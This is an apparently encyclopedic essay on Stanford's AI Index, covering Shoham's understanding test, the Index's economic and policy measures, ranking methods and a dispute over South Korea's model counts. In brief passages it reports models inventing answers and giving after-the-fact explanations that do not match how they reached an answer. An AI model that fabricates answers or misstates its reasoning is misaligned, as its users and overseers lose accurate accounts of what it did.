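They told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. Then they asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't settle it, so "I don't know" would have been an excellent answer. ChatGPT put the events in the order B, C, A, although it had just said that A started first. When reminded that events have duration, it changed the order to A, C, B, with an equally confident explanation.

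The verdict on ChatGPT is an informed judgement about the models of 2023, much like Shoham's remark about five-year-olds in 2017. A single ridiculous answer could have been enough to fail ChatGPT if the question had been drawn at random from a defined scope, because an agent within the limit would answer such a question ridiculously only about once in 2,000 times. But the question was an illustration, so this calculation does not apply.

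Nobody appears to have published a run of the full test on a model from 2025 or 2026. At least one of the paper's complaints, that models can't say "I don't know", is out of date. By 2025, Anthropic was reporting that Claude declined by default to answer questions about unfamiliar people, although it sometimes made up an answer instead. The higher benchmark scores since 2024 suggest that current models would reach the passing grade in many more subjects. But the scores don't measure how often those models give ridiculous answers, so whether any would pass the whole test is unknown.

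### Compact procedures and invented explanations

Shoham had presented some of these ideas at Stanford on 10 May 2023. The abstract in Stanford HAI's *Yoav Shoham* (2023) gives his conclusions as "spoilers". He sided with Turing, thought language models as then built were necessary but not sufficient, and found the question more interesting than the answer. The 2024 paper is more cautious about the way forward, leaving open whether larger models will be enough or whether developers will have to combine them with older rule-based methods. It ends by agreeing with Turing that no human ability is certain to remain beyond machines.

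By 2026 Shoham had come to favor combining the two. He again told Calcalist that language models were necessary but not sufficient, this time for reliability. His remark that business customers won't trust a system that is wrong 5% of the time sets a stricter standard than the 2024 test, which allows many wrong answers as long as they aren't ridiculous. If the 5% are all ridiculous, the system exceeds the test's limit by about a hundred times.

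In the same interview he said that understanding requires a compact procedure that works across many problems. On this view, memorizing a multiplication table does not amount to understanding multiplication. The 2024 definition has no such requirement, so a big enough table would pass. In practice the two views lead to mostly the same conclusions, because a scope like multiplication has too many questions for any table to hold, and an agent that passes must have something more compact.

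Researchers can also look for compactness directly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reserves the highest of its three grades of understanding for models that have replaced memorized facts with a compact internal mechanism. Some networks make this change abruptly. After a long period in which they seem only to memorize examples, they start to answer new questions correctly, and measures of their internal complexity usually fall. This criterion is close to Shoham's distinction, but it relies on the kind of internal inspection that the 2024 paper treats as uninformative.

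His complaint about explanations is harder to reconcile with a test based only on behaviour, because it concerns what happens inside language models. He told Calcalist that they sometimes explain an answer afterwards in a way that does not match how they reached it. This does not affect the basic test, which gives no credit for explanations, but the quicker version assumes that the agent used the procedure it describes.

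Strictly, the quicker version only requires the model's future answers to match the procedure it states. If Claude's sums always match those it would get by carrying the 1, the examiner can safely credit it with addition, even though it works them out another way. An examiner can check for this match by asking more questions, but explanations were attractive partly because they reduced the number of questions needed. Alternatively, the model can write a program for a computer to run, so that the answers do come from the stated procedure. The paper suggests asking for code, and Shoham similarly told Calcalist that a system should use a calculator for mathematical problems. A pass would then be evidence about the model and its tools together, not the model alone.

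## Counts, surveys and rankings in the Index: policy, ethics and economics

Benchmarks and Shoham's test concern what AI systems can do, but most of the AI Index covers how much money, research, law-making and public debate AI attracts. The 2017 AI Index acknowledged that its data came mostly from the United States and that it had no figures on the diversity of people working in AI, government and corporate investment, the effects of AI in particular industries, or risks to society.

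### How the Index filled its gaps

The committee filled some of these gaps within a year. For the 2018 edition, it collected patents by country, a McKinsey survey of which companies had adopted AI, descriptions of government initiatives and counts of how often legislators mentioned AI. The wider country data showed that 83% of the AI papers published in 2017 came from outside the United States, so the first report's focus on America had been a serious limitation. The 2018 edition also included some figures on gender, which showed that about 80% of AI professors at the leading universities in its sample were men.

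Other subjects got their own chapters later. The next table gives a typical measure for each. Most of the recent figures are from Stanford HAI's 2026 edition.

| Subject | First edition with its own chapter | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 2019 | AI jobs made up 1.32% of US job adverts in October 2019, up from 0.26% in 2010 |
| Ethics | 2021 (called responsible AI since 2024) | 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 |
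| Policy | 2021 | More than 30 countries and regions had followed Canada in publishing a national AI strategy by December 2020 |
| Diversity | 2021 | Women made up 29.6% of AI researchers and developers in Canada |
| Public opinion | 2023 | 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 73% of experts |
| Science and medicine | 2024 (separate chapters since 2026) | 5% of more than 500 studies of clinical AI used real clinical data |

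The Index has still only partly filled two of its original gaps. Diversity no longer has its own chapter, although the research chapter has figures on gender, which show no meaningful progress in any country since 2010. The Index also still has much better data on private investment than on public spending. It puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the committee warns that the Chinese figure probably understates China's total because it leaves out government investment funds.

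### What counts and surveys can show

Investment is a poor guide to how capable a country's AI models are, and better evidence of what investors expect to earn. Private investors put 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China in 2025, yet in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one.

Counting laws has a similar problem. A law that restricts AI, a law that pays for research and a law that removes earlier restrictions each add one to the total, and the total doesn't show whether anyone enforces them. A rule can also exist without having its intended effect. For example, about half of American middle and high schools have a policy on AI, but only 6% of teachers say the policies are clear.

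The number of AI incidents, meaning cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, rose by 55% in 2025. AI may have become more dangerous, but people also used it more, and journalists may have reported more of what went wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often people used AI as well as how often it failed.

Survey results depend heavily on what counts as a yes. According to the 2026 edition, 88% of organizations use AI, but the share using AI agents is below 10% in nearly every business function. A company where one team drafts adverts with a chatbot counts as an adopter, and so does a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Opinion surveys require less inference because they are meant to measure what people think. The 50-point gap between experts and the public is good evidence that they disagree about jobs, but it doesn't show which group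 is right.

### What the measurement workshop found hard to count

The Index's organizers knew about many of these problems. On 30 October 2019 they brought more than 150 specialists to Stanford to discuss them, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarized over 40 of the talks. The most basic difficulty was deciding what counts as AI. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Perrault gave the example of self-driving cars. AI is essential to them but is a small share of the cost of building one, so counting all investment in them as AI investment would exaggerate the total.

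Companies can also exaggerate their involvement in AI. Daria Mehra of Quid, the firm that supplies the Index's investment data, told the workshop that some companies develop new AI, others apply it, and some are "just posers" that put the term in their company information. If more companies start calling themselves AI companies, investment in AI will appear to rise even if nobody builds anything new. Michael Page of Georgetown University found the same risk in American government spending, because agencies may rename existing programs with AI keywords. He added that government spending has different functions in different countries, so direct comparisons are misleading.

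Some metrics can also understate AI's use or benefits. Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School pointed out that companies rely heavily on open-source software, so their software spending is a poor measure of how much AI they use. Companies may also take a long time to become more productive after adopting AI, so a low productivity figure may mean either that AI is not useful or that companies have not yet reorganized around it.

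Even fairly clear counts can support opposite conclusions. The economist Chenggang Xu reported that China was closing the gap with the United States in total AI papers and citations, but not in papers with at least 1,000 citations. Someone worried about the size of China's research workforce might prefer the totals, while someone interested in major discoveries might prefer the count of highly cited papers.

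Ethics was even harder to measure. Pedro Avelar, Marcelo Prates and Luis Lamb searched the titles and abstracts of conference papers for words related to ethics, and the committee used counts of this kind in the 2021 edition. The counts are a useful measure of how often researchers mention ethics, but researchers could mention fairness constantly while the field's products became less fair.

Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco gave an example of how badly a count can mislead. Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company planning a city development, held a workshop with Indigenous people that produced 14 recommendations. The company's final 1,500-page plan mentioned the consultation many times but included none of the recommendations. Counting consultations would have made this look like a success. Thomas argued more broadly that people start to manipulate a measure once it becomes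 a target.

Governments classify much of their work on autonomous weapons, and data on AI in developing countries were scarce, so there was little to count in either area. Where researchers can choose what to measure, the Stanford economist Susan Athey recommended short-term measures that predict the long-term outcome people care about. This is a useful standard for the Index. Job adverts, for example, are worth tracking if they predict later changes in employment, but much less so if companies are just adding "AI" to adverts for jobs they were filling anyway.

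### The comparison with GDP

When Stanford announced the Index in 2017, it promised that the Index would measure technological progress the way GDP and the S&P 500 track the economy and the stock market. In March 2020, Jeffrey Funk, who writes about technology bubbles, and Gary Smith, an emeritus economics professor at Pomona College, rejected the comparison in *Stanford's AI Index Report*, published on the site Mind Matters. The site belongs to the Walter Bradley Center, which discusses AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". It is therefore not neutral about whether machines can match people, but Funk and Smith's main argument does not depend on that belief.

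Funk and Smith called the Index a "well-intentioned hodgepodge" of data related to AI. Unlike GDP, which measures the goods and services an economy produces, conference attendance does not measure what AI produces. They compared such figures to the website traffic that excited investors in the dot-com boom. One popular measure of traffic counted every file a browser downloaded, so companies put dozens of images on a page to raise their numbers. Funk and Smith wanted to know instead whether AI was making people more productive in fields such as advertising, law and health care.

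Funk and Smith were right about GDP, because economists can add haircuts and lorries by price, but papers, laws and job adverts have no common unit. Their objection is weaker against Shoham's original aim of giving the debate a factual basis. Not all the measures they listed were about activity. One was the time needed to train a large image classifier, which fell from about three hours to 88 seconds in under two years. Funk and Smith welcomed this but doubted that such rapid progress could continue. They quoted Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, who said nobody could afford experiments costing nine figures. Developers have since spent that much. The 2024 AI Index estimated the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million.

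Six months after the article, Perrault made a similar point about productivity in his interview with Stanford HAI. He said that productivity growth had lagged despite the technical advances, and that nobody really knew how much of Google's revenue came from AI. He added that people could now ask their phones many more questions a day without necessarily getting more done.

The Index now has some of the evidence Funk and Smith wanted. Studies cited in the 2026 edition found that AI made people 14% to 26% more productive in customer support and software development, but that it helped less, or even slowed them down, when a task needed more judgement. These studies cover particular kinds of work, so they do not show what AI has done for the whole economy. The same edition estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, who often pay nothing for it. GDP largely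 misses benefits like this, so a collection of separate measures has one advantage over it.

### The AI Vibrancy Index of 2017

Without prices, combining the Index's measures into one number requires another way to make them comparable. The AI Index 2017 Annual Report tried this with its experimental AI Vibrancy Index, which divided the number of AI papers, enrolment in AI courses and venture investment in AI startups each by its level in 2000, then averaged the three results. If papers had tripled since 2000, enrolment had quadrupled and investment had doubled, the index would stand at 3.

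This looks like equal treatment, but the choice of base year gives some measures more influence than others. The following figures are invented.

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Students | 100 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Investment ($ million) | 600 | 100 | 600 | 300 |

With 2000 as the base year, the three ratios are 4, 4 and 1 for 2010, which average 3, and 6, 4 and 0.5 for 2015, which average 3.5. The field seems to have become livelier from 2010 to 2015. With 2003 as the base year, the same data give ratios of 2, 2 and 6 for 2010, which average 3.3, and 3, 2 and 3 for 2015, which average 2.7, so the field seems to have declined.

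Investment was very low in 2003, so using that year as the base makes every later change in investment look large, and the fall in investment after 2010 outweighs the growth in papers. The index's actual base year, 2000, was the height of the dot-com boom. If investment in AI startups was unusually high then, the published index gave too little weight to its later growth.

### Ranking countries

The committee later used the word "vibrancy" for a tool that compares countries. In *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the tool scaled every measure from 0 to 100, multiplied it by a weight that users could adjust, and divided the total by the number of measures available for that country. A country with data only on its strengths could therefore score higher than one with complete data.

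The current version is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which Fattorini, Maslej and five colleagues, including Shoham, describe in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). The tool covers 36 countries and combines 42 measures in eight groups. On each measure, the leading country scores 100, the lowest scores 0 and the others fall proportionally between them. The tool then takes a weighted average within each group and another across the groups. If a country has no figure for a measure, the tool uses the median for all countries. This removes the advantage of reporting only strengths, but it gives a middling score to a country that may be doing badly.

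Four senior members of the Index team each proposed a set of default weights, and the team used the median for every group and measure. Research got a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6 and policy 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion got 2 each, and diversity got 1. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them lower weights because the data were patchy. This is a reasonable way to avoid rewarding countries for bad data, but it means the ranking mostly reflects what is easiest to measure.

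Some of the measures are crude. On one of them, the tool gives a country full marks for having a national AI strategy, whatever the strategy contains and whether or not anyone carries it out. Under the tool's weights, this measure is worth 4.4 points out of 100, more than the 4.25 points that separated the United Arab Emirates, in fifth place, from Japan, in ninth, in the 2023 ranking. The public opinion group uses the volume and tone of social media posts, because the team could not find any opinion surveys that had the same questions every year.

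The United States came first in 2023 with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17 and the United Kingdom with 27.21. Singapore, in tenth place, had 18.15. The scaling helps explain why the countries below the top two are so close together. The United States had $67.22 billion in private investment that year and China, in second place, had $7.76 billion, so every country except the United States scored less than 12 out of 100 on that measure. With such small gaps, a modest change in the weights can move a country several places. The ranking's creators acknowledge this and encourage users to try their own weights.

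Adjusting for population changes the order, putting Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third. Both rankings are valid. A company deciding where to find the most AI researchers needs the totals, while a government assessing how well a small country is doing for its size needs the figures per head. In the main ranking, the United States leads China by enough to stay ahead under many reasonable changes in the weights, but the difference between sixth and eighth place matters little.

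### South Korea's missing models

Governments care about their positions in such rankings, and South Korea has objected to its figures more than once. The 2024 edition credited the United States with 109 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), China with 20 and South Korea with none, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report* (2024). But the same edition ranked South Korea first in the world for AI patents per head. Kim Ju-ho, a computing professor at KAIST, wrote in *Where is our AI command center?* that the country's science ministry and some experts had questioned the data. Kim thought Koreans should publicize their work better instead of correcting other people's reports.

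Fattorini and colleagues on the Index team later conceded part of the problem, acknowledging that their sources on foundation models were mostly in English and underrepresented some countries. For this reason, they gave the number of foundation models a weight of only 3 out of 10.

The next dispute was about "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations. The 2026 edition, published on 13 April, listed five such models from South Korea for 2025. The ministry announced that this placed the country third in the world, as The Korea Times reported in *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026). Ten days later, the ministry said that the list had omissions and that Stanford would raise the number to eight after a request for further checks, according to DigitalToday (2026).

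The original count also missed models from the United States and China. *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) gives the original figures as 50 for the United States and 30 for China. In the revised edition they are 59 and 35. The ranking did not change. South Korea's move from five models out of a maximum of 50 to eight out of 59 would add only about 0.13 points to its vibrancy score, using the 2024 weights and assuming that the lowest country has no notable models.

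The corrections matter more for trends. The 2025 edition's figures for 2024 add up to 62 models across the seven countries listed in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*. Epoch AI has since added many more, and a chart in the revised 2026 edition shows 98 for 2024 and 102 for 2025. A reader who compared the two editions would think the number had risen by about 65%, but the updated data show a rise of 4%. The text of the revised edition still describes a fall. Stanford HAI warns that Epoch AI's list is not a census and that the totals change from one edition to the next.

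The eight models are also a poor measure of South Korean ability. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two companies from its program to develop Korean foundation models, as reported in DigitalToday's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*. NC AI missed a benchmark threshold, and Naver Cloud's model was not original enough because it reused some existing weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Both companies have a model among the eight, yet in April the ministry welcomed the new total as recognition of how well Korean models performed.

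### Company ties and private data

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the project's mission as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data. Five of the 18 steering committee members list a company among their affiliations: Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, JPMorgan Chase and, in Shoham's case, AI21. The 2026 edition counts 14 notable models from Google in 2025 and seven from Anthropic. Mishra and colleagues list AI21 among the Index's sponsors, along with Google, OpenAI and McKinsey, so Shoham's company helped pay for a project he had founded. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and also supplies the Index's survey of how many organizations have adopted it.

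Even so, Epoch AI rather than the committee chooses the notable models, and the committee publishes results that reflect badly on its members' companies, such as the finding that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Some measures are easier to check than others. The South Korean ministry could get its total corrected because the models were public and it could name the missing ones. An outsider who doubts the investment figures can download the totals behind the charts, but would need Quid's records to see which companies it counted as AI companies.
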